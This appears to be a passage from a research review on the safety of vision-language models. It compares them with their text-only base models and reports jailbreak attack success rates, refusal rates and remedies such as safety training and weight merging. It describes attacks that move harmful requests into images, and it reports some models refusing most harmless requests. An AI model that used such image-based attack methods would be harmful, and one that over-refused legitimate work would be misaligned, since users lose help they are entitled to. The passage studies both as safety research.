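Software engineering offers more direct evidence on how often studies of closed models can be repeated. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 articles from two 2024 conferences. Of the 69 that used OpenAI models, 18 seemed to have complete code and data, and only five of those ran. The team repeated each experiment several times and checked whether the published figure fell within the range that covered 95% of the new results. It fully reproduced none of the five, though two seemed partly reproducible.

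Changes to the models don't fully explain this. Thirteen of the 18 studies failed before that point because their materials were incomplete or would not run, and open weights alone would not have prevented that.

A replication can also find the same effect but a smaller one, and a reader who checks only whether the effect persists may count that as a success. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) repeated an earlier study of code generation on 195 tasks. In the original study, the model passed 47.7% of tasks with a plain prompt and 51.6% when the prompt included worked examples. In the replication, the figures were 42.3% and 43.6%, so the benefit of the examples fell from 3.9 percentage points to 1.3.

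Replacing the old model with a newer one instead tests whether a published technique is still worth using. In *What Survives the Next Model?*, Salsabil, Saha and colleagues (2026) started with 321 papers from a 2026 software engineering conference. They narrowed these to 47 that used a language model in an automated technique and had suitable public materials, then picked 35 at random. A language model read each paper and wrote two prompts for its task, one of which included the steps of the original method. The researchers gave both prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than the original studies had used, with no tools and no second attempt. They compared the better of the two results with the one in the paper.

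The single prompt beat 13 of the 35 techniques, had mixed results against nine and lost to 13. The claim that a simple prompt could replace between 37% and 63% of them is based on these counts, with the mixed results included in the higher figure. The outcome depended heavily on the task. One code-generation technique had passed 61.9% of its tests, and the prompt passed 78.9%. But a program-analysis technique had scored 90.8 on a 100-point accuracy measure, and the prompt scored 43.1.

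These numbers are rough, because a budget of $15 per paper covered the full test set for only 15 papers and the newer model may have seen some of the tests in training. More importantly, Salsabil and colleagues repeated the original evaluations but did not run the original techniques on the newer model. Their result shows that a new model with a simple prompt can match an old model with an elaborate method, but not whether that method would improve the new model too.

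The gap would be serious in research on defences. Suppose a defence lowers an old vision-language model's attack success rate from 60% to 20%, and a new model without it scores 15%. The defence may still be useful on the new model, but researchers can only find out by testing it there. If the rate falls to 3%, the defence is still very useful, and if it stays at 15%, the defence is useless. *One Model, Two Modes* includes new tests of this kind for earlier defences.

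*When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat an earlier study exactly, on GPT versions that OpenAI was about to shut down, before trying other model families. This order is sensible because, without the exact repeat, a different result on a new model might only reflect a mistake in the setup.

### What a study should record

Published weights are of limited use without a description of how the study used them, because another group would need at least those details to repeat an image-safety test.

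| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The exact version, its source and the numerical precision; for a closed system, the full version name and whether the test used the app or the programming interface |
| Image preprocessing | The final size in pixels, any cropping, padding or splitting, and the file compression |
| Prompt template | The complete text, including any system prompt, and the position of the image within it |
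| Decoding settings | The temperature or other rule for choosing tokens, the maximum length and the number of attempts |
| Judge | The model version, its instructions and the rule that turns labels into a score |
| Date | The day of download for open weights, and the first and last day of testing for closed systems |

Two groups that test the same checkpoint on the same photographs can still run different tests if their software preprocesses the images differently, which is easy to overlook. LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, so a photograph of 1,344 by 1,008 pixels has to be altered first. One program might shrink it to 448 by 336 and crop the sides, which removes a quarter of the picture. Another might shrink it to 336 by 252 and pad the rest, which keeps the whole picture but makes everything in it smaller. A warning label near the left or right edge would be missing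 from the first version and perhaps illegible in the second.

The app and the programming interface can also offer different models. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026 but kept it available through the programming interface, so a later test there would be of a model that ChatGPT users no longer had. For open models, Michaelov and colleagues recommend recording the hardware and software too, since both can change a model's output even when the weights are identical. The judge's details belong on the list because different judges can label the same response differently.

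For closed systems, even a complete record may not allow anyone to repeat the test. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how language models describe themselves, therefore lists each model's exact identifier, reasoning settings and query dates, and treats the saved measurements, rather than the live systems, as the reference for its numbers. An image-safety study could similarly keep every image as sent and every response as received. Other researchers could then relabel the responses with a better judge, even after the company had withdrawn the model.

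## Comparing released models with the language models they were built from

A vision-language model that gives a harmful response may have inherited the weakness from its language model or acquired it during vision-language adaptation. It may also show the weakness only when there is an image. Researchers can separate these possibilities by sending the same requests to the vision-language model and to the text model it was built from. They need access to both models, which in practice means open weights.

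### Splitting the change in two

The comparison takes three measurements. Let *A* be the rate of harmful responses from the original text model, *B* the rate from the vision-language model without an image, and *C* the rate from the vision-language model with an image. The total change is then

*C* − *A* = (*B* − *A*) + (*C* − *B*)

The difference *B* − *A* is the weight effect. Both models receive the same text, so the difference comes from how adaptation changed the weights. The difference *C* − *B* is the image effect, because the weights stay the same and only the input changes.

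Suppose developers make two vision-language models, X and Y, from one text model, which gives harmful responses to 10 of 200 requests. With images, each model gives harmful responses to 50.

| Invented example | Text model | Without an image | With an image | Weight effect | Image effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 5% | 12% | 25% | +7 points | +13 points |
| Model Y | 5% | 22% | 25% | +17 points | +3 points |

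Y has lost much of its caution in text-only conversation, while X mostly fails when it is given an image. A tester who always included an image would find no difference between them. Y's developers might restore text examples of refusal to the training data, but X's developers would need refusal examples that include images.

It helps to record the result for each request as well as the totals. Model X's harmful responses without an image rose from 10 to 24. That could mean 14 new failures and no improvements, or 20 new failures and 6 improvements. The weight effect is 7 points either way, but the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points in the first case and 4.9 in the second.

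The text model can't process images, so nobody can measure how an image would affect the original model. The image effect therefore includes whatever the model learned about handling images during adaptation. The text must also be identical in every test. If the vision-language model's prompt template adds a system prompt and the text model's doesn't, the effect of that prompt will look like an effect of the changed weights.

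### A study of three pairs

Pantazopoulos and colleagues expected adaptation to make models less safe. They tested this by comparing LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna 13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat 7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat 7B.

In the test described earlier, the researchers asked 40 questions, both plainly and with each of four jailbreak prompts. For the vision-language models, they added a blank or a relevant image, using CLIP to choose the relevant image from LLaVA's training images by how closely it matched the question. They removed 38 of the 1,800 responses as unusable.

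All three vision-language models gave harmful responses more often than the text models they were built from. LLaVA's rate was 6 percentage points above Vicuna's on the plain questions and 27.5 points above with the jailbreak prompts. The Qwen and InternLM pairs showed the same pattern, with fewer harmful responses overall.

The 6-point LLaVA gap on 40 questions amounts to two or three questions, so chance could explain it. The 27.5-point gap on the 160 jailbreak queries amounts to 44 queries, which is hard to attribute to chance even though the same 40 questions appear four times each.

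The relevant image also led to more harmful responses than the blank one on plain questions, but fewer with a jailbreak prompt. Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggest that a model has to balance its safety training against responding to the question and image, and that a jailbreak prompt outweighs the image. They think the more likely cause of the overall decline is forgetting, since a model trained without examples of refusals during adaptation may become less likely to refuse. They didn't test either explanation.

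It also didn't measure the weight effect on its own, because the vision-language models were always given an image. The blank image was meant to simulate text-only input, but a model still has to process it. The gap between LLaVA with a blank image and Vicuna therefore combines the weight effect with the effect of adding the image.

The comparison between Qwen-Chat and Qwen-VL-Chat may also be flawed. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) lists the text model inside Qwen-VL-Chat as Qwen-7B, although it specifies the chat version of Llama 2 for another model in the same table. If Alibaba added vision to the plain Qwen-7B and trained it for conversation afterwards, both chat models were built from Qwen-7B rather than one from the other, and the gap between them would partly reflect two separate rounds of chat training.

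### How much the image changes

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, gave ten open vision-language models harmful requests based on 472 harmful intents. The requests came with no image, a blank image, a harmless photograph or a harmful image, among other conditions. GPT-4o labelled each response as refusing or complying. The study did not test the original text models, so its results show how the image affects refusal, but not how refusal is affected by the weight changes made in building the vision-language models.

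A model counts as "adapted" if its developers added a vision encoder to an existing language model, and as "native" if they released it as multimodal from the start. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused.

| Model | Type | No image | Blank image | Harmful image | Change from no image to harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | adapted | 90.7 | 85.2 | 76.9 | −13.8 |
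| Qwen3-VL-2B | adapted | 85.6 | 95.6 | 95.6 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | adapted | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.1 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | adapted | 97.8 | 97.0 | 96.8 | −1.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | adapted | 92.3 | 91.2 | 91.5 | −0.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | adapted | 90.9 | 90.9 | 87.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | native | 99.6 | 98.3 | 98.1 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | native | 98.5 | 98.3 | 97.5 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | native | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | +5.0 |
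| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | native | 79.2 | 71.8 | 67.8 | −11.4 |

The median change in refusal rate is a fall of 1 point, which could be due to chance in a single model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GLM-4.1V refused much less often with a harmful image, and Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often. In about half the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused without the image but complied with it, the model referred to the picture before answering. Model type doesn't predict the direction of the change, though ten models are too few to rule out a modest difference between types.

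Adding a blank image is clearly not equivalent to using text alone. It lowered GLM-4.1V's refusal rate by 7.4 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 5.5, but raised Qwen3-VL-2B's by 10. The 5.5-point drop is almost as large as the 6-point gap between LLaVA and Vicuna on plain questions. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) warns that even blank or irrelevant images can draw harmful responses to requests that models would refuse as text, but its experiments are on LLaVA-1.5. Of the ten newer models, only two became noticeably less safe with a blank image.

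A higher refusal rate isn't always an improvement. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 6.1% of harmless requests without an image and 41.6% with a harmful image. Its extra refusals of harmful requests may therefore reflect a general tendency to refuse when there is a picture. A paired comparison should include harmless requests too.

Refusal rates fall further when the harmful content moves from the text into the image. *MMAligner* (2026) compared text prompts with image-and-text prompts of the same meaning and found that refusals were an average of 31.61% lower for the image-and-text prompts across four open models. LLaVA and its successor LLaVA-NeXT refused fewer than 5% of the harmful image-and-text prompts. Two judge models both classified at least 97% of the harmful prompts as keeping their intent. This is good evidence that the prompts matched, but weaker evidence that LLaVA interpreted both versions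 correctly.

*Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) made a similar comparison on three reasoning models, each with a safety reminder in its prompt. Across 100 test items, the attack success rate rose from 0.0% to 51.5% for LLaVA-CoT, from 25.3% to 39.2% for R1-OneVision and from 2.0% to 21.0% for MiMo-VL-7B-RL. The written request also became less explicit when the image was added, so these increases are not due to the image alone. As expected, they are larger than the changes Li and colleagues measured with the request still in the text.

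Tests that omit the original text model also can't show why a vision-language model has a low refusal rate on text-only prompts. *Text2VLM* (2025) found that LLaVA and VILA models refused less often when harmful prompts included images, especially on medical questions. On the other datasets, they often failed to refuse even when the prompts were text alone. Adapting the text models to handle images may have weakened their refusals, or the text models may never have refused such requests reliably.

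### Why three pairs can't identify the safest design

Pantazopoulos and colleagues chose models that connect vision and language in different ways. The pairs also differ in several other respects, so the results are not enough to rank the fusion mechanisms or to conclude that LLaVA's projected tokens do the most damage.

| Vision-language model | Text model | Vision encoder during adaptation | Adaptation data |
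|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna, 13B | frozen | image instructions and shared ChatGPT conversations, with no effort to include refusals |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Qwen-Chat, 7B | updated, then frozen for the last stage | partly in-house |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | InternLM2-Chat, 7B | updated in later stages | academic data, text instructions and an in-house collection |

LLaVA's larger gap could come from its connector, from Vicuna's safety training being easier to undo, or from training data without refusals. Three pairs can't separate these causes, because no two pairs differ in only one of them. Because some of the training data is private, the researchers also couldn't rule out that a text model had already seen the jailbreak prompts.

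Vision-language models built on the same text model can produce quite different results. According to *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, CogVLM and LLaVA-1.5-7B both use the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna 1.5. On harmful requests with harmless images, the attack success rate was 68.5% for CogVLM and 87.5% for LLaVA. With harmful images, the order reversed, with 74.4% for CogVLM and 72.6% for LLaVA. The cause is unclear because CogVLM also has a different connector, different training data and 17 billion parameters in total.

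A vision-language model built from a safer text model is not necessarily safer itself. In the same table, MiniGPT-v2, which uses the chat version of Llama 2, failed on 88.2% of the harmful requests with harmless images. mPLUG-Owl2, which uses the plain version without Meta's chat and safety training, failed on 72.2%. The two models also differ in many other ways.

### Llama 3.2 Vision and its frozen language model

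The weight effect should be zero for Llama 3.2 Vision, because Meta kept the language model frozen. *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta's announcement of the models, says that freezing it kept all the text-only capabilities intact. It calls the 11-billion- and 90-billion-parameter vision models drop-in replacements for the matching Llama 3.1 text models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters.

The structure of the released files fits that description. In the discussion *Extracting language model only*, a user named mariboo tried to extract the language part of the 90B model and counted 87.7 billion parameters instead of the expected 70 billion, because the language part has 20 added cross-attention layers as well as the 80 original layers. A member of Meta's Llama team confirmed in the same discussion that, without an image, the model gives the same results as the 70B text model.

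On Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, another user removed the cross-attention layers from the 11B model and loaded the remaining weights into the structure of Llama 3.1 8B. The names and sizes of all the parts matched, apart from eight extra vocabulary entries, which the user cut. This check did not compare the values of the weights. Subtracting one set of weights from the other would show whether the values are the same.

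One report, IBM's *Meta Llama 3.2 models now available on watsonx*, says the vision models scored slightly higher than their Llama 3.1 counterparts on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, although identical weights should give identical scores on identical inputs. Different test settings are the most likely explanation, but the discrepancy is a reason to check the weights before assuming they match.

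No published study seems to have compared Llama 3.2 Vision with Llama 3.1 on the same harmful requests. Such a test would take little compute, and the text-only half would be a useful check on the method. If the two models responded differently to the same text under the same settings, the first things to check would be the prompt template and the software.

The half of the comparison with images would be more informative. Freezing the language model preserves its behaviour only when the prompt has no image. With an image, the cross-attention layers change the text vectors as they pass through the network, and the model may refuse more or less often. Meta says it added safety data during the later training of Llama 3.2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes later training that updated only the vision parts. If Meta followed the same procedure for Llama 3.2, the safety data could affect only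 responses to images, and any change in harmful responses between this pair of models would depend on an image being present.

### The robustness study of LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision

The comparison by Fox and colleagues measured accuracy on 500 ordinary questions about images, not refusals, so it doesn't fill this gap. Fox and colleagues tentatively suggest that Llama's cross-attention layers and much larger training set made it more robust to altered images. But the two models differ in too many ways for the study to show that the architecture was responsible.

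A more basic problem is Llama's low score on unaltered images. It answered only 42.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 87.4% for LLaVA, although Meta reports 75.2% for Llama on the full test. Fox and colleagues think their setup, such as the prompt format or image preprocessing, was probably the cause. They argue that this matters little because they compare changes in accuracy. But a model that starts with fewer correct answers has fewer to lose, and the comparison looks different when the changes are measured as a share of the starting score.

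| Largest change to any pixel, as a share of the full range | LLaVA: points lost | LLaVA: share of correct answers lost | Llama: points lost | Llama: share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 7.0 | 8% | 6.6 | 15% |
| 3.1% | 8.4 | 10% | 9.8 | 23% |
| 6.3% | 10.6 | 12% | 6.6 | 15% |
| 50% | 20.0 | 23% | 5.4 | 13% |
| 100% | 36.0 | 41% | 10.2 | 25% |

With the three smallest alterations in the table, Llama lost a larger share of its correct answers than LLaVA did, and at 3.1% it lost more points too. It was more robust on both measures only with large alterations. Its losses also don't grow steadily with the size of the alteration, which they would if the test measured robustness well. With 500 questions, the margin of error is about 4 points.

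It is unclear which model Fox and colleagues tested. They call it "Llama 3.2 Vision-8B-2", but Meta's announcement lists vision models with only 11 and 90 billion parameters. They may have been counting only the 8-billion-parameter language model inside the 11B version. A paired comparison with the underlying language model would not have fixed the study's problems, since a text model can't answer questions about pictures. Such comparisons work only for requests that make sense without the image.

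### Which models still have a text-only twin

Few current model families are suitable for a full paired comparison. *A failure of Imagination* needed both a language model from before vision training and the same model afterwards, with updated weights. It found three candidates: the Qwen-VL family, Mistral's Pixtral and LLaVA.

The paper's main experiment shows how to measure the effect of changing a model's weights correctly, though it tests ability and not safety. The researchers gave each vision-language model and its text model the same task in text, which was to count rectangles and trapeziums from the coordinates of their edges. The vision-language models received no image, not even a blank one. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did about as well as their text models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral Nemo, so changing the weights hardly affected their performance on this task. LLaVA got 7% right and its text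 model 9%, but LLaVA got only 6% even with the picture, so its result is weak evidence. Changing the weights could still have affected refusals, because a model can become less cautious without losing its abilities.

| Vision-language model | Possible text-only twin | Suitability for a paired comparison |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna 1.5 | suitable, but an old model |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5 | suitable, if the researcher matches the training stage |
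| Pixtral 12B | Mistral Nemo 12B | suitable, with the same condition |
| Qwen3-VL | Qwen3 | suitable, with the same condition |
| InternVL3.5 | the language model its developers started with | probably suitable, since Li and colleagues class it as adapted |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | Llama 3.1 | suitable, but the weight effect should be zero |
| Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 | none, if developers included images from the start | image effect only |
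| Chameleon | none | image effect only |

The condition about training stages is easy to miss because companies often release both a plain version of a text model and one trained to follow instructions. If the developers added vision to the plain version, the instruction-following text model and the finished vision-language model were built separately from it, as may be true of Qwen-Chat and Qwen-VL-Chat. Comparing the finished model with the plain version doesn't solve this problem, because the plain version has had little or no training in refusal.

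Extracted language models can also mislead researchers. Hugging Face's *qwen3-8b-vlbackbone-text* is the language part of Qwen3-VL-8B, saved as a separate text model. It contains the weights as they were after vision training, so its output is identical to that of Qwen3-VL-8B without an image. A researcher who used it as the "before" model would find a weight effect of exactly zero, however much vision training had changed the weights. The right "before" model is the text-only Qwen3.

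When developers include images from the start of pre-training, *A* in the formula doesn't exist, and researchers can measure only the image effect. Developers may also call a model "native" when it began as a text model, so the label doesn't prove that images were included from the start. Researchers have to use the training description to determine whether an earlier text-only checkpoint existed and whether the developers released it.

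When a vision-language model has no text-only counterpart, a text model of similar size from the same company is a poor substitute. Gemma 4 and an older text-only Gemma, for instance, would differ in their text data and safety training as well as in vision. To find out how early exposure to images affects refusals, researchers would have to train two models on the same text, one with images and one without.

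## Training matched models to separate the causes

Released models differ in so many ways that comparing them usually can't show which difference weakened a model's refusals. Researchers who train the models themselves can change one factor, such as the backbone (the text model that gains vision), and keep the rest the same. They can only do this with training recipes they can afford, so most of the evidence comes from 7-billion-parameter models built like LLaVA-1.5.

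### The Prismatic models

Karamcheti and colleagues trained the Prismatic family to find out which design choices improve performance on images. After reproducing LLaVA-1.5, they trained a series of models, changing one part of the recipe each time. They kept the random starting values and the order of the training examples fixed, and used LLaVA-1.5's data except when testing the effect of the data. They then combined each model's scores on twelve benchmarks. In the table, *p* is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect.

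| Factor | Options compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training stages | two or one | one stage did better (*p* = 0.006) |
| Vision encoder during training | frozen or updated | updating it did worse (*p* = 0.004) |
| Type of encoder | CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 or an image classifier | CLIP and SigLIP did best |
| Backbone | plain Llama 2 or Vicuna 1.5 | no clear difference (*p* = 0.35) |
| Text-only conversations in the data | included or removed | no clear difference (*p* = 0.14) |
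| Passes through the data | one or two | two did better (*p* = 0.005) |

Skipping the connector-only first stage also reduced training compute by 20–25%. Karamcheti and colleagues therefore used a single stage in all their later experiments. Doing the same would give safety researchers one less thing to match between models, although the study didn't test whether the first stage affects refusals.

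The result for text-only conversations shows why that check matters. LLaVA-1.5's training data include about 40,000 conversations that users had with ChatGPT, and the only safety examples in the data are those in which ChatGPT declines an offensive or unsafe request. Removing the conversations hardly changed scores on the twelve benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have had no reason to keep them. But when the researchers tried openly racist prompts, a model built on plain Llama 2 gave racist answers if it was trained without the conversations, and had at least minimal safeguards if it was trained with them. The researchers call this testing cursory and give no failure rates, so it is evidence of an effect but doesn't show how large the effect is.

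Other researchers have used the Prismatic models for transfer tests because the differences between them are known.

### Adapting Llama 2 on filtered data

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied the matched approach to safety in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* They took Llama 2 Chat 7B, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and adapted it on LLaVA's data. To rule out harmful training examples as the cause of any change, they first removed every example whose text was flagged as unsafe by Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. They also removed images that a second classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable. They tested the model every 400 steps during about 10,000 steps of training, using Llama Guard 3 to classify its responses as safe or unsafe.

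During training, the attack success rate on text-only requests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, a weight effect of 44 points in the terms of the paired comparison. These averages depend mostly on WildJailbreak, a set of requests disguised by jailbreak prompts, where the rate rose from 10.9% to 58.1%. On SorryBench, it rose by about 20 points, from 6.5% to 26.2%. SorryBench's requests are more direct, so its result is the better guide to how training affects responses to plainly asked harmful questions.

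On three benchmarks with images, the adapted model's average attack success rate was 96.2%. Llama 2 can't process images, so this figure has no baseline. Subtracting 54.4 from 96.2 doesn't give the effect of adding images, because the image benchmarks contain different requests. The high rate could reflect the model's loss of refusals, the images themselves, or requests that are harder to recognise as harmful, and the experiment can't separate these.

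Adaptation left the model's average score on seven text benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages unchanged at 51.4%. XSTest contains safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The original model refused 68.0% of them and the adapted model 19.6%, so part of what Llama 2 lost was a tendency to refuse too much.

That explanation doesn't fit the Vicuna results. When Lee, Kim and colleagues repeated the test with Vicuna 1.5 7B as the backbone, the text attack success rate rose from 11.6% to 58.7%, while refusals of harmless requests fell only from 27.3% to 25.3%. Vicuna became less likely to refuse harmful requests in particular.

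### What the filtering experiment leaves open

Lee, Kim and colleagues conclude that the adaptation process itself reduces safety, even when the data are safe. Their experiment shows that a model can lose much of its caution without training on examples the filter flags as harmful, but this decline has two other possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that the filter removed useful examples. Llama Guard 3 checked the questions as well as the answers, so it may have discarded conversations in which ChatGPT declined a harmful request, the examples that gave the Prismatic models their minimal safeguards. If so, the filtered data were cleaner than LLaVA's original data but worse for teaching refusal.

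The other possible explanation is that any long period of further training would have had a similar effect. Lee, Kim and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary fine-tuning often weakens a language model's safety training. The study has no control in which the same Llama 2 is trained for the same number of steps on only the text of the same examples, so its results can't be used to work out how much the images contribute.

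The Vicuna test doesn't settle whether filtering matters either. The paper gives results for its own Vicuna-based model and, in another table, for the released LLaVA-1.5 7B, which Liu and colleagues trained from the same backbone on unfiltered data. The two sets of figures are identical on all four measures. Two separately trained models would almost never match this closely, so both tables probably show results for the same model. The Vicuna result is still good evidence that the decline isn't peculiar to Llama 2 Chat, though both backbones descend from Llama 2.

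The paper also tests three other released models, LLaVA-NeXT 8B, Phi-3-Vision and MiniCPM-V 2.6. Text attacks succeeded against them 56% to 86% of the time, and image attacks 91% to 98%. The paper doesn't test the text models they were built on, so these rates can't show how much of the weakness came from adaptation.

### Restoring refusals

Lee, Kim and colleagues then compared several ways to make the adapted models safer. Two used VLGuard, a set of safety-training examples with images. Mixed training combined VLGuard with LLaVA's instructions in a single dataset, while sequential training used VLGuard in a separate step afterwards.

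Preference training raises the probability of the better of two responses to the same request relative to the worse one. Meta had already trained Llama 2 Chat on human preferences, which would have obscured the effect of further preference training, so the researchers switched to Tulu 2, a model with the same architecture and no preference training. They trained one version on text-only preferences and another on SPA-VL, a dataset of preferences about responses to images.

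All figures in the table are percentages. The last column is the average score on three benchmarks of ordinary questions about images.

| Model | Text attack success | Image attack success | Harmless requests refused | Image questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, before adaptation | 10.4 | – | 68.0 | – |
| Llama 2 Chat, adapted | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 64.3 |
| with mixed safety training | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 64.1 |
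| with sequential safety training | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 42.3 |
| Tulu 2, adapted | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 | 65.3 |
| with text preferences | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 | 63.4 |
| with image preferences | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 61.3 |

Safety training on one kind of input often did little to reduce failures on the other. Training on text preferences cut Tulu's text failures by 24 points but its image failures by less than 5. Mixed training nearly eliminated image failures on two of the three benchmarks but lowered text failures by only 10 points. Testing the mixed model only with images would have missed the remaining text failures.

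Sequential training worked on both kinds of input, but the model then refused 73.2% of harmless requests. That is only 5 points more than Llama 2 Chat refused before vision was added. Vicuna's refusals of harmless requests rose much more, from 27.3% in the original text model to 92.8%.

The sequential model's drop to 42.3% on image questions is partly misleading. It comes almost entirely from one benchmark, MME, where the score fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. On the other two benchmarks, the model lost 5.2 and 2.8 points. MME questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 2% is probably refusing or answering in a form that the scoring program can't match.

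Safety also depends on which parts of the model are trained on the safety data. *SPA-VL* (2024) compares preference training of the language model alone with preference training of the language model and connector together, changing nothing else. Training the connector as well made little difference to safety on text, but it made the models consistently safer on tests with images, perhaps because the connector learned to pass on more information about harmful content.

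### Merging two models

Weight merging avoids another round of training by averaging the weights of existing models. Lee, Kim and colleagues took the safe but overcautious sequential model and a second version of the adapted Llama 2 with extra training on conversations about images. With θ for a model's full set of weights, the merged model is

α × θ(safe) + (1 − α) × θ(conversational)

They tried several values of α and chose 0.4, so a weight of 0.10 in the safe model and 0.20 in the other became 0.16 in the merged model. Its attack success rates were 0.3% on text and 0.7% with images, as low as the safe model's, and it answered 61.6% of the image questions correctly.

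On Vicuna, merging lowered refusals of harmless requests from 92.8% to 31.1% and kept both attack success rates at about 1%. But the merged model scored 49.4% on image questions, down from 61.1% before any safety training. The loss on Llama 2 was under 3 points. Merging was clearly the best of these methods for combining safety with few needless refusals, though how much accuracy it loses on image questions depends on the backbone. The researchers chose α using the same benchmarks they report, which probably makes the merged Llama 2 model look a little better than it is.

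### Which layers have to change

Earlier research had identified layers 6 to 14 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B (numbered 0 to 31) as important for recognising and declining harmful requests. Lee, Kim and colleagues gave harmful questions to the original and adapted models and compared their hidden states (the vectors each layer produces) at the final position in the text. The similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was close to 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14 and about 0.2 in the deepest layers. It also fell as training progressed.

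The paper's abstract calls this an analysis of the model's weights, but the analysis compares hidden states. Each layer works on the output of the layer before, so a change to the weights in layer 3 can alter the hidden states in layer 10 even if layer 10's weights stay the same. Low similarity in layers 6 to 14 therefore doesn't show that the damage happened there. Two models will also have different hidden states if one is about to refuse and the other is about to comply.

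A second experiment gives better evidence, because it changes the training itself. The researchers repeated the adaptation with different groups of layers frozen.

| Layers frozen | Text attack success | Image attack success | Image questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 58.6% | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| 0–5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 65.1% |
| 6–14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 65.2% |
| 15–31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 48.3% |

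Freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered text failures by 17 points without hurting performance on image questions. But text failures stayed well above the original rate of 10.4%, and failures with images barely fell. Freezing the 17 upper layers didn't help, so the benefit doesn't simply come from changing less of the model. On Vicuna, freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered text failures by 11 points.

The first row should match the adapted Llama 2 in the earlier table, which had a text rate of 54.4%, but it is 4 points higher. If the gap comes from a second training run, differences of a few points between matched models may be due to chance.

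### Changing only the data

Filtering out harmful examples doesn't teach a model to refuse. In *Safe-LLaVA*, a study of privacy, Kim, Sirnam and colleagues (2025) removed unwanted content and also added refusals. (Their model is unrelated to the similarly named SafeLLaVA.) They used GPT-4o to check LLaVA's training data for mentions of a person's race, gender, age, eye colour or weight. If a question asked for one of these, they replaced the answer with a refusal. If only the answer mentioned one, GPT-4o rewrote it in neutral terms, so that "a young Asian man" became "a person". They left all other examples unchanged.

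They then trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on the new data and separately retrained it on the original data with the same settings. The supplement to the later conference version, *Safe-LLaVA* (2026), confirms that only the data differed. A GPT model judged the responses.

| Measure | Released LLaVA-1.5 | Retrained on the original data | Trained on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions refused | 0.6% | 9.6% | 98.5% |
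| Direct questions refused despite an instruction not to refuse | 0.6% | 7.1% | 96.3% |
| Image descriptions that mention none of the five attributes | 1.7% | 6.3% | 91.6% |

The effect of the new data is far too large to be due to chance, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Retraining LLaVA-1.5 on its original data (middle column) also raised refusals of direct questions by 9 points. Researchers who compare their own model with a downloaded one can therefore mistake a difference in training setup for the effect of their change.

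The change to the data combined added refusals with neutral descriptions, so the study can't show whether neutral descriptions alone would have made the model refuse direct questions. GPT-4o's cleaning was also imperfect. In a manual check of 500 examples, it had correctly fixed 132 of the 146 that needed it and had flagged another 28 unnecessarily. Performance on general benchmarks without people in them changed little, with small losses on two and gains on three.

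Together with the Prismatic result, this suggests that refusals in the training data matter more than the absence of harmful content. The evidence about dangerous requests is indirect, because questions about someone's eye colour are a narrow and easily recognised category.

### Matched designs on very large models

Matched experiments can be large. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues paired the vision encoder of Kimi K2.6 with GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and with several smaller frozen language models. They trained a connector for each language model, similar to the one for GLM-5.2.

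The best-controlled part of the study used four sizes of Qwen3 with the same encoder, connector design, data and training settings. Scores on MMMU-Pro, the test of university-level questions about images, were 31.9% at 4 billion parameters, 41.3% at 8 billion, 45.3% at 14 billion and 43.4% at 32 billion. Scores without the images stayed flat, so the gain came from better use of the images. Models larger than these had different training setups, so GLM-5.2's higher score of 56.8% can't be credited to size alone. GLM-5.3, trained with GLM-5.2's recipe, scored 62.9% with images and 41.9% without, under slightly different test settings.

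None of this work measured safety, but the design would suit a safety test well. Researchers could give GLM-5.2 the same harmful requests with and without an image. Because the language model is frozen, any difference would be due to the image and the connector, not to changes in the model's weights. They would need to count unusable responses separately, since 44.5% of GLM-5.2's responses to questions with several images contained no readable answer, compared with 1.7% without the images.

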